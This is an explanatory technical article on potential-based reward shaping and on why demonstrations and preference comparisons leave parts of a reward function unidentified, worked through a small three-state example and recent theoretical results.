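# Potential-based shaping: the part of a reward function that behavior does not reveal

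## Reward functions, reward learning and the shaping term

Potential-based shaping alters the reward function in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act. It adds to the reward for each step a term that depends only on the states before and after that step, and these terms cancel over a complete course of behavior. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method to speed up learning by guiding the agent with extra rewards without changing which behavior is best. The same property is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward function from behavior, because observation can't distinguish between two reward functions that lead to the same behavior.

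### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of choice over several steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a distribution of start states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to the step from state s by action a to state s′. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy from a start state produces a trajectory, a complete course of behavior, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

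G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A simple example has three states, A, B and End. The agent starts in A, where the action "short" leads to End for a reward of 1 and "long" leads to B for a reward of 0. From B, "finish" leads to End for 2 and "back" leads to A for 0. End is a terminal state, so the episode stops there and the agent earns nothing more. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, "short" returns 1, while "long" followed by "finish" returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the longer route is better. A less patient agent, with γ below 0.5, would choose "short" because the delayed 2 would be worth less than the immediate 1.

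Three more quantities describe how good a state or action is under a given policy. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from s when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. It equals the expected sum of the immediate reward and γ times the value of the next state. The advantage is the difference between the two, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Under the optimal policy of the small problem, V(B) is 2 and V(A) is 1.8. The action value of "short" is 1, so its advantage is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Going "back" from B has an action value of 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and an advantage of −0.38. The optimal actions, "long" and "finish", have an advantage of zero, and no action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy.

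Many authors use a simpler reward r(s,a), or even r(s), which ignores where the step ends. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging R(s,a,s′) over the possible next states gives an r(s,a) with the same expected returns. But the average depends on the dynamics, so the two rewards are equivalent only under those dynamics. In the small problem, every action has a single possible outcome, so the distinction does not arise.

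### Inferring a reward from what people do or judge

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, whereas reward learning infers the reward function from evidence about what somebody wants. One reason to do this is that, for complex tasks, it is hard to write down a reward that reliably produces the intended behavior. Another is to understand the agent itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labor economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to quantify the tradeoffs in physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer who records expert pilots and drivers. All three have a log of situations and choices but never observe the reward.

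Machine learning researchers call the inference of rewards from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning. Econometricians worked on almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Kang proves that the two standard models coincide when their assumptions about noise match. Researchers can also infer rewards from other evidence. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists preferences between pairs of behaviors, ratings and scalar evaluations, and notes the complaint that full demonstrations can take much time and effort. People can also interrupt a robot or correct its path. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections alike as noisy choices from a set of options. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is the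 inverse temperature and the reward is that of the behavior the option represents. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person chooses the best option more reliably.

A choice is evidence about a reward only if the observer assumes something about how rewards lead to choices. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model. In the simplest model, the demonstrator is optimal. Another model, the Boltzmann-rational policy, allows for suboptimal choices by picking each action with probability proportional to exp(β × optimal advantage). In the small problem with β = 1, such an agent in state A takes "short" about 31% of the time, because the weight on "short" is exp(−0.8), or about 0.45, and the weight on "long" is exp(0) = 1. The related maximum causal entropy policy maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness. Skalse and Abate motivate this policy with a traveler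 who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes because they may miss a connection.

How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on what the observer wants it for. A wrong reward is acceptable for making a machine imitate an expert, as long as it produces the right imitation, but not for learning what the expert was trying to achieve.

### Grouping rewards by the data they would produce

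*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turned this remark into a precise test. It represents a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data this reward would produce, such as a policy, a distribution of trajectories or a ranking. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees f(R*). Given unlimited data, a sensible learning algorithm will find some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R*), but nothing in the data favors one such reward over another. The function f therefore divides the space of all rewards into classes, with two rewards in the same class exactly when they produce the same data. A reward is identifiable up to a class if unlimited data of this kind would narrow it down to one of these classes and no further.

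The same device covers the use of the reward. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever the user wants to compute, for instance an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In words, all the rewards that the data leave together must give the same result.

Suppose that "finish" gave a reward of 3 instead of 2 in the small problem. The optimal policy would still be "long" and then "finish", so an observer of optimal behavior would find both rewards in one group. Either reward is sufficient for acting well in this problem, but the observer cannot learn from the data how much "finish" is worth. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is more informative because it makes mistakes, and the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. With β = 1, the share of "short" in state A would fall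 from about 31% to about 15%, and an observer with enough data would notice. This inference requires knowing β, because doubling every reward and halving β would leave the behavior unchanged.

Anyone who knows the Boltzmann-rational policy can find the optimal one by taking the most probable action in each state, so two rewards that give the same Boltzmann-rational policy also give the same optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. So if a kind of data is too ambiguous for some purpose, processing the same data differently will not help.

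The groups apply to a best case, in which data is unlimited and the demonstrator behaves as modeled. Skalse and colleagues concede that people are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational. Small samples and wrong models add errors of their own. More data and a better estimator can reduce those errors, but not the ambiguity within a group.

### The shaping term

When rewards are rare or late, an agent may wander for a long time before it receives one. Reward shaping addresses this by adding intermediate rewards for signs of progress, but careless shaping changes the task. Klassen (2016), in course slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode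 in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, because it earned reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal.

The same mistake can occur in the small problem. Suppose a designer wants to encourage the detour and adds a bonus of 4.5 for "long". Going "long" and then "finish" now returns 6.3. Alternating "long" and "back" forever collects the bonus on every second step and returns 4.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, so the best policy never reaches End.

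The cure is to charge the agent on leaving a state for what it received on arriving. A potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to terminal states. Potential shaping replaces

R(s,a,s′) by R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. After discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the agent cannot accumulate shaping reward by going around a loop. Ng and colleagues showed that adding this term preserves the optimal policy for any potential, and that adding a term of any other form can make the agent behave suboptimally unless one assumes more about the MDP. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policy, as utility theory had long established. Some authors, including Kang, write the shaping term with the opposite sign, which describes the same family of rewards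 because −Φ is also a potential.

The condition that terminal states have zero potential matters because, if the episode stops at End, no later step subtracts Φ(End). With Φ(End) = 10, "short" would return 1 + 9 = 10, while "long" and "finish" would return 1.8 + 8.1 = 9.9, so the worse route would have the higher return. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives zero potential at terminal states as the only requirement on Φ when episodes have finite length.

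No potential changes which policies are optimal, but a useful one gives a rough estimate of how promising each state is. In one test that Klassen describes, the agent had to cross a grid to the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of -1, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng and colleagues used a potential of minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is approximately the value of each square, and also tried half that amount. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports substantial reductions in learning time from potentials of this sort. Wiewiora's later paper, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, helps explain why. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Q-values set from the potential.

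The technique is still in use. *PGPO* (2026) uses the difference of potentials to assign credit to steps in multi-turn agent tasks, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods, many of which adjust the guidance while the agent is learning. For reward learning, the relevant case is a fixed potential and the family of rewards it generates. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that family as a single objective. When an agent must do well under a range of possible rewards, the method keeps one representative of each family, because rewards that differ only by shaping do not need to be guarded against separately.

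In the small problem, let Φ(B) = 5 and let Φ be zero at A and End.

| Step | Leads to | Original reward | Added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "short" | End | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| A, "long" | B | 0 | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B, "finish" | End | 2 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −3 |
| B, "back" | A | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

The two reward tables give the same return for every complete trajectory from the start state, although they seem to reward different things. In the original, B is valuable only as a way to reach the 2 at the end. In the shaped table, reaching B looks like the prize and finishing looks like a punishment. Going "long" and then "finish" returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the original table and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8 under the shaped one. "Short" returns 1 under both. Going "long", then "back", then "short" returns 0.81 under the original table and 4.5 − 4.5 +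 0.81 = 0.81 under the shaped one. In general, as Skalse and colleagues record, shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory by the potential of the state it starts from, and here that potential is zero.

Finding out whether this agent cares about reaching B, or only about what comes after it, requires telling these two tables apart. Which observations, of what the agent does or of how a person judges it, would make that possible?

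## Why policies stay the same, and what demonstrations can reveal

Watching the agent in the small problem cannot show whether it values reaching B for its own sake. Both reward tables lead to the same choices, whether the agent is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or follows a maximum causal entropy policy. A short piece of algebra shows why. Working through the same algebra in reverse shows how much an observer can learn from the agent's choices.

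### How the added terms cancel

A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory. Suppose one starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Shaping adds a term to each of its three rewards, and discounting multiplies the later terms by γ and γ²:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the next one. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), so only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a fragment of n steps, with return G before shaping and G′ after it,

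G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

In the small problem, with Φ(B) = 5 and γ = 0.9, the one-step fragment "long" ends in B and its return rises from 0 to 4.5. The fragment "finish" starts in B and its return falls from 2 to −3. "Long" followed by "back" starts and ends in A, where the potential is zero, so its return stays at 0.

In a trajectory that goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks towards zero while Φ(sₙ) stays within fixed limits, because there are finitely many states. The end term disappears and

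G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose where it starts, so this is a fixed charge that no behavior can avoid or reduce.

The γ in the shaping term has to be the agent's own discount factor. Suppose a designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. The agent now gains 5 on entering B and loses 5 on leaving, but the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 4.5. Each round trip from A to B and back therefore earns 0.5. Repeating the trip forever returns 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.6. Taking "long" and then "finish" returns only 5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 2.3, so the best policy would be to keep moving back and forth between A and B.

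The cancellation can also fail when episodes end. If an episode ends after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the return, and the agent can influence this term by choosing when and where to stop. This is why a potential of 10 at End made "short" the better route, and any Φ(End) above about 8.9 has the same effect. If Φ(End) is below about −2.2 and the other potentials are zero, the agent does best by never finishing, because "long" and "finish" would return less than the 0 it gets from moving between A and B forever.

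Skalse and colleagues treat a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward at every later step. If the environment instead kept applying the shaping term after End, with Φ(End) = 10, every further step would reduce the reward by 10 − 9 = 1, and the discounted total of these penalties would exactly cancel the leftover bonus. Because there are no such penalties in a terminal state, its potential has to be zero.

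### Optimal, noisy and entropy-seeking agents

The value of a state is the average return of the trajectories that start there, and shaping lowers each of those returns by the same Φ(s). The same is true of the trajectories that start with a particular action. Hence, under any policy,

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The advantage is the difference between an action's value and the state's optimal value. Shaping shifts both by the same amount, so the advantage does not change. In the shaped table, for example, the optimal value of B is 2 − 5 = −3, and going "back" is worth −5 + 0.9 × 1.8 = −3.38. Both values are negative, but "back" is still worse by 0.38, as it was before shaping.

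An optimal policy uses only actions whose optimal advantage is zero, and shaping does not change these advantages, so the policy stays optimal. Shaping also preserves the ranking of all policies, because it lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the start states. The preserved ranking is useful because learning algorithms often stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

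A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that depends only on β and the optimal advantages. With β = 1, it takes "long" in A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.690 and "finish" in B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.38)) = 0.594. These probabilities are the same for both tables.

The maximum causal entropy policy needs a separate proof, because its bonus for randomness changes the values themselves. It rests on a "soft" action value, which satisfies

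Q_soft(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) + γV_soft(S′)], where V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ_soft(s,a)).

Here E is the average over the next state S′. The expression for V_soft, a log-sum-exp, acts as a smoothed maximum. At β = 1, it lies between the largest action value and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ_soft(s,a)).

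Adding a constant c to every action value in a state raises the state's soft value by exactly c. The soft value is a log-sum-exp of the action values, so adding c multiplies every term in the sum by exp(βc), and taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns this factor into c.

Now guess that shaping lowers the soft action value by Φ(s), just as it lowers the ordinary one. By the property above, V_soft also falls by Φ(s) in each state. Putting the guess into the right-hand side of the equation for the shaped reward gives

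E[R(s,a,S′) + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) + γV_soft(S′) − γΦ(S′)] = Q_soft(s,a) − Φ(s).

The guess solves the equation because the two terms in γΦ(S′) cancel. Kang proves that it is the only bounded solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size, whereas two different solutions would have to keep their gap. The shift of −Φ(s) multiplies the weight of every action in a state by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

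The two models of noisy choice can still give very different choice probabilities. In the small problem with β = 1 and no bonus for randomness after End, the entropy-seeking agent takes "long" in A with probability 0.851 and "finish" in B with probability 0.352. In B it usually goes back, because every further choice earns another bonus, and at β = 1 those bonuses are large compared with the rewards. An observer who applied the wrong model to the data would infer the wrong reward, but could not distinguish the original table from the shaped one with either model.

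### Why no other term is safe everywhere

The other half of Ng and colleagues' theorem is that only potential-based terms preserve the optimal policies under all dynamics.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, connect this result to physics, where the word "potential" comes from. Physicists call a force field conservative if the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. Similarly, Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if any two infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. A shaping term, treated as a reward on its own, is conservative because every infinite trajectory from s has return −Φ(s).

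A shaping term that is safe in every environment must be conservative. To sketch the argument, suppose a designer wants to add a term F(s,a,s′) that is not conservative. Then two routes from some state collect different amounts of F, say 3 and 1. Imagine an environment where the agent's only real choice is between these routes and the original reward favors the one with less F by 1. Adding F makes the other route better by 1, so the optimal policy changes.

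We still need to show that every conservative term is a shaping term. If F is conservative, its discounted total is the same along every trajectory from a given state s. We write this total as −Φ(s). It equals F for the first step plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s,a,s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives the shaping formula, F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Most designers don't need a term to be safe under all dynamics. Someone who builds an agent for a grid world may not know where all the walls are but can rule out diagonal jumps. Jenner and colleagues represent such partial knowledge as a graph of the transitions that might be possible, and consider every MDP that stays within the graph. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the graph, potential shaping remains the only safe addition even for this much smaller set of dynamics.

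In a single known environment, changes other than shaping can also preserve the optimal policy. In the small problem, for example, lowering the reward for "back" from 0 to −10 leaves the optimal policy the same. The same change can alter the optimal policy in other problems. If the reward for "short" were 5, an agent in B should go back and collect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 rather than finish for 2, but with a reward of −10 for "back" it should finish. An observer who has seen optimal behavior only in the original problem cannot tell whether the reward for "back" is 0 or −10.

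### From a policy back to a reward

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, an observer can work out exactly which rewards are possible. The most probable action in each state has an advantage of zero. The advantage of any other action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most probable action, divided by β. This is log(0.310 / 0.690), or about −0.8, in state A and log(0.406 / 0.594), or about −0.38, in state B. An observer who knows β and has enough data can estimate both advantages as precisely as desired.

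The values of the states are missing, and nothing in the choices reveals them. The observer can pick any numbers for V(A) and V(B), keep V(End) at zero, and calculate a reward for each action from

r(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − γV(s′).

The small problem has four rewards, and the data supplies only two numbers, so two remain free. Each row in the following table starts from a different pair of assumed values.

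| V(A) | V(B) | "short" | "long" | "finish" | "back" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.8 | −3 | 1 | 4.5 | −3 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.2 | 10 | 0 | −9.38 |

The top two rows show the original and the shaped reward. All four rows make a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 behave identically, but they seem to describe agents that want very different things. When both values are zero, the rewards equal the advantages. An agent with those rewards seems to want only to avoid mistakes, and it would not need to plan, since choosing the highest immediate reward always leads to the best result. The last row looks like the reward of an agent eager to leave A by either exit.

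Any two rows differ by a shaping term whose potential in each state is the difference between the assumed values. Between the top two rows, for example, the potential is 2 − (−3) = 5 in B and zero in A. In a deterministic environment, unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational agent therefore leave only the shaping term undetermined.

The same is true for the maximum causal entropy policy. If two rewards lead to the same policy, their soft action values can differ only by an amount D(s) that is the same for all actions in a state. Their soft state values are the log-sum-exp of these action values, so they also differ by D(s). It follows from the equation for Q_soft that the expected rewards differ by D(s) − γE[D(S′)], which is a shaping term with potential −D.

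The information is lost between the action values and the policy. An observer who could see the action values Q(s,a) would know the expected reward of every action, because it equals Q(s,a) minus γ times the expected value of the next state. But a policy depends only on how the actions in each state compare with each other, not on the value of the state itself, which a potential can change.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

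Uncertain outcomes create a second ambiguity. Suppose "long" reaches B with probability 0.8 and slips to End with probability 0.2, and the reward is 0 either way. If the reward changes to 1 for reaching B and −4 for slipping, the expected reward is still 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so all action values stay the same. The agent behaves as before, and an observer can't tell whether the reward function penalizes slipping itself.

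This is successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It means changing the rewards for the possible next states in any way that preserves the expected reward of each state and action. It also includes any change to the reward for an outcome that cannot happen. In the small problem, the reward for ending up in B after "short" could be a million, because "short" never leads there. But the balance between 1 and −4 depends on the probability of slipping, so it no longer holds if the agent moves to an environment where slips are more common.

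Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy and a maximum causal entropy policy each determine the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics, γ and β.

The simpler reward r(s,a) does not allow successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues remark that it also rules out some shaping terms in stochastic environments, since γΦ(s′) varies with the next state. Replacing Φ(s′) with its expected value gives a term that depends only on s and a and has the same effect on behavior, so their remark could make the remaining ambiguity seem smaller than it is. Kang states the theorem for r(s,a) in this form, and it holds for every bounded potential.

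An observer usually sees an agent's trajectories rather than its policy. This makes little difference for these two noisy models, because such agents eventually try every action. Their trajectories reveal the policy in every state they can reach, but place no constraint on the rewards for steps out of unreachable states.

### What optimal behavior leaves open

An optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes, so an observer never learns how costly they would be. Skalse and colleagues describe the rewards that fit such behavior with a function Ψ, which assigns a value to each state. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the old one if some Ψ satisfies

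E[R₂(s,a,S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Such a Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The optimal actions must reach this value, and every other action can fall short of it by any amount.

In the small problem, let Ψ be the original values, 1.8 for A and 2 for B. Then the reward must be 0 for "long" and 2 for "finish", but it can be anything below 1.8 for "short" and anything below 2 − 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.38 for "back". This range includes the reward of −10 for "back". With that reward, however, the advantage of "back" would fall from −0.38 to −10.38, and a Boltzmann-rational agent would choose it about 3 times in 100,000 visits to B instead of about 4 times in 10.

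Mistakes are informative only if they occur often enough for an observer to estimate their frequency. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in principle reveals the difference between a reward of −10 and one of −12 for "back", but an observer would need hundreds of thousands of visits to B to see the action even a few times. With less data, the demonstrator's behavior would look optimal.

The result for optimal policies holds only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Otherwise, the observer cannot conclude that an unused action is worse, and even a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behavior because it makes every action optimal, as Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000. Skalse and colleagues admit that their assumption may be demanding but consider the consequences mild if it is wrong. An observer who mistakes an unused action for a bad one may infer a reward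 that excludes some good options, but not one that recommends a bad action.

When two actions are equally good, the demonstrator can choose between them with any probability, and it could in principle encode its entire reward function in the digits of that probability. The theorem also excludes this contrived case, by assuming that the demonstrator's policy depends only on which actions are optimal.

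Trajectories from an optimal agent reveal even less than its policy, since the agent may avoid large parts of the environment. Suppose a third action in A leads to a new state C. If the agent never takes it, the observer learns only that going to C is no better than the agent's usual route. The rewards available in C could still be very large if the penalty for getting there is large enough. If the best course of action from C had a value of 100, the penalty for the step into C would have to be more than 88.2, because −88.2 + 0.9 × 100 equals the 1.8 that the agent gets from its usual route.

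### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached the main identification result long before machine learning researchers did. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the reward for each action in each period includes a private shock, a random amount that only the decision maker observes. People choose the best option given these shocks. For example, a worker may turn down a better-paid job to stay near a sick parent. The economist's data doesn't record the parent's illness, so the choice looks partly random.

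Researchers usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random numbers. If the actions have values Q(s,a) before the shocks, the probability that action a has the highest value after them is then exp(Q(s,a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q(s,a′)) over all actions. If the shocks also average zero, the expected value of the best option is the logarithm of that sum. These are the formulas for the policy and the soft value of an entropy-seeking agent with β = 1.

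This is why the two models coincide when the shocks have standard size and an average of zero, as Kang proves. One model attributes the variation in people's choices to circumstances the observer can't see, and the other attributes it to a preference for randomness. No record of states and actions can be used to tell which model is correct. If the shocks have some other average, all action values shift by the same constant and the policy stays the same.

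Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that a potential is essentially the only part of the reward that choice data of this kind leaves undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave the corresponding result for entropy-seeking agents in 2021. In Kang's version, two rewards r(s,a) lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term that uses the expected potential of the next state. Economists commonly deal with this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor action" in every state. Cao and colleagues also studied data from several environments.

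### Continuous states and limited data

Most of these theorems assume a finite list of states and actions, which does not fit a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the result for entropy-seeking agents to very general spaces, including continuous ones. Their tasks have a fixed number of steps, and the potential can vary from step to step but must be zero after the last one. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes in places the agent visits with probability zero.

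Those places do not depend on the reward, so the result is not circular. An entropy-seeking agent gives every action some probability under any bounded reward, so all such agents reach the same places. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also characterize shaping terms as the rewards under which no action has an advantage over any other, whatever policy the agent follows.

Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed, energy use and distance from obstacles, and try to learn the weights. If one of the features is itself a shaping term, its weight has no effect on behavior, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. Some weighted combinations of features may also be shaping terms, even if no single feature is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these combinations are the directions in which the agent's optimal value, including the bonus for randomness, has no curvature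 as the weights change. These directions are the same for all weights, so a researcher who knows the dynamics can find them before collecting any demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the squared error in the weights that demonstrations can reveal, and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measure the error from the weights that would fit best with unlimited data, so the bound holds even if no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behavior exactly, although the best-fitting weights may then imitate it poorly. Along directions without curvature, demonstrations give no information, however many there are. The results are theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that they still need testing in practice.

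## Comparisons: when they miss the shaping term and when they detect it

Instead of demonstrating a task, a person can watch two pieces of behavior and choose the better one. Some comparisons reveal as little about the potential as demonstrations do, because shaping preserves the ranking of complete trajectories from a given start state. Others reveal the reward of every possible step. How much comparisons reveal depends on which pieces of behavior people see and what they judge about them.

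The usual model treats a comparison as a noisy choice between two options. If the behaviors have returns G₁ and G₂, the person prefers the first with probability

P = exp(βG₁) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))].

Only the difference between the returns matters. With β = 1, equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.731. An observer who has seen the same comparison often enough can estimate P and work out the difference from

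G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

### Complete trajectories

In the small problem, "long" followed by "finish" returns 1.8 and "short" returns 1. At β = 1, a person prefers the longer route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.690. The probability is the same under the shaped table, and would be under any other potential, because shaping lowers both returns by Φ(A).

This cancellation requires both episodes to start in the same state. Suppose some episodes start in B, and a person compares "finish" from B with "short" from A. Under the original table the returns are 2 and 1, so the person prefers "finish" with probability 0.731. Under the shaped table the returns are −3 and 1, and the probability drops to 0.018. An observer with enough of these comparisons could tell which table is right.

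Comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect a potential that has the same value in every start state. If the start states are A and B, and Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 5, shaping lowers the return of every complete trajectory by 5, so no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for this kind of shaping and the rewards for steps that no trajectory can reach. If there is only one start state, every potential meets the condition, and the potential is as uncertain as it is with demonstrations.

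The proof starts by comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory. This determines all returns up to an additive constant k, the unknown return of the reference. If the returns of two rewards differ by the same k on every complete trajectory, they differ by k on every trajectory through a given state s, whatever the agent does after s. The two rewards must therefore differ by the same amount on every continuation from s. This amount depends only on s, and it is the potential that turns one reward into the other. If the person reported exact returns instead of comparing trajectories, k would be zero, and only potentials that are zero in all start states would remain.

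Comparisons of complete trajectories can detect successor redistribution, which demonstrations cannot, except where it concerns outcomes that cannot happen. In the earlier example where "long" sometimes slips to End, rewards of 1 for reaching B and −4 for slipping lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0 for both. But a person who compares trajectories sees whether the slip happened. At β = 1, they prefer a trajectory with a slip over "short" with probability 0.269 if the reward for slipping is 0, and 0.007 if it is −4.

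### Fragments

Shaping changes the return of an n-step fragment by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so two fragments from the same start can shift by different amounts if they end in different states. Suppose a person sees only the first step from A and compares the rewards. Under the original table, "long" has a reward of 0 and "short" has a reward of 1, so the person prefers "long" with probability 0.269. Under the shaped table, "long" has a reward of 4.5 and the probability rises to 0.971.

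Some pairs of fragments do not reveal the shaping term. The rewards for "finish" and "back" are 2 and 0 in the original table and −3 and −5 in the shaped one. Both steps start in B and end in a state with zero potential, so shaping lowers both rewards by 5. The difference remains 2, and the person prefers "finish" with probability 0.881 under either table.

With a sufficiently wide choice of fragments, nothing about the potential stays hidden. Skalse and colleagues compare a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is zero. The difference in return is then just the reward for the step, and the observer can calculate it directly:

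R(s,a,s′) = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

For "long", P is 0.5 under the original table and 0.989 under the shaped one. Repeating this comparison for every step gives the whole reward function, except for steps the dynamics make impossible. However, it is odd to ask people to compare something with nothing, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on allowing such flexible comparisons. If people compare only single steps with each other, the observer learns the difference between any two rewards but can't tell whether the same constant has been added to all of them.

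### Why mistakes help

The choices of a person who never made mistakes would show only which behavior has the higher return. A noisy person's mistakes also reveal how much higher that return is, as they do in demonstrations.

Skalse and colleagues use two small examples to show that how much a noiseless ranking of fragments reveals about the reward depends on the task. In the first, the agent always stays in the same state and chooses between rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the smaller reward twice gives the same return as taking the larger one once, and this tie determines the ratio between the rewards but not their overall scale. In the second, the agent gets a positive reward for leaving its first state and zero afterward. Ranking any number of fragments then shows only that the first reward is positive.

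A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, and this matters when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can take a safe action for 0 or a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. The ranking is the same for any positive prize, with winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, which the ranking doesn't show.

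The same problem can arise even when no luck is involved, if people see only short fragments. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can either fail at once, for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour. Without discounting, the detour is better than failing if the penalty for each step is 4, and worse if it is 6. In both cases, a person who ranks single steps puts every step of the detour above failing.

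Boltzmann noise solves both problems in theory, but it can require an extreme amount of data. At β = 1, a person would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to a prize of 11 about 2 times in 100,000, and to a prize of 9 about 12 times in 100,000. The observer must detect this difference to know whether the gamble is worth taking. People's mistakes must also follow the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal how much better one option is than another, and Knox and colleagues call relying on noise for this information "an undesirable crutch".

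Another way to learn the sizes is to ask about lotteries, for example whether a person prefers a gamble or a safe outcome. Economists have long measured utility this way. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories determine the reward up to its scale and a potential that is equal in all start states, again leaving aside unreachable steps.

### Judging rewards or judging decisions

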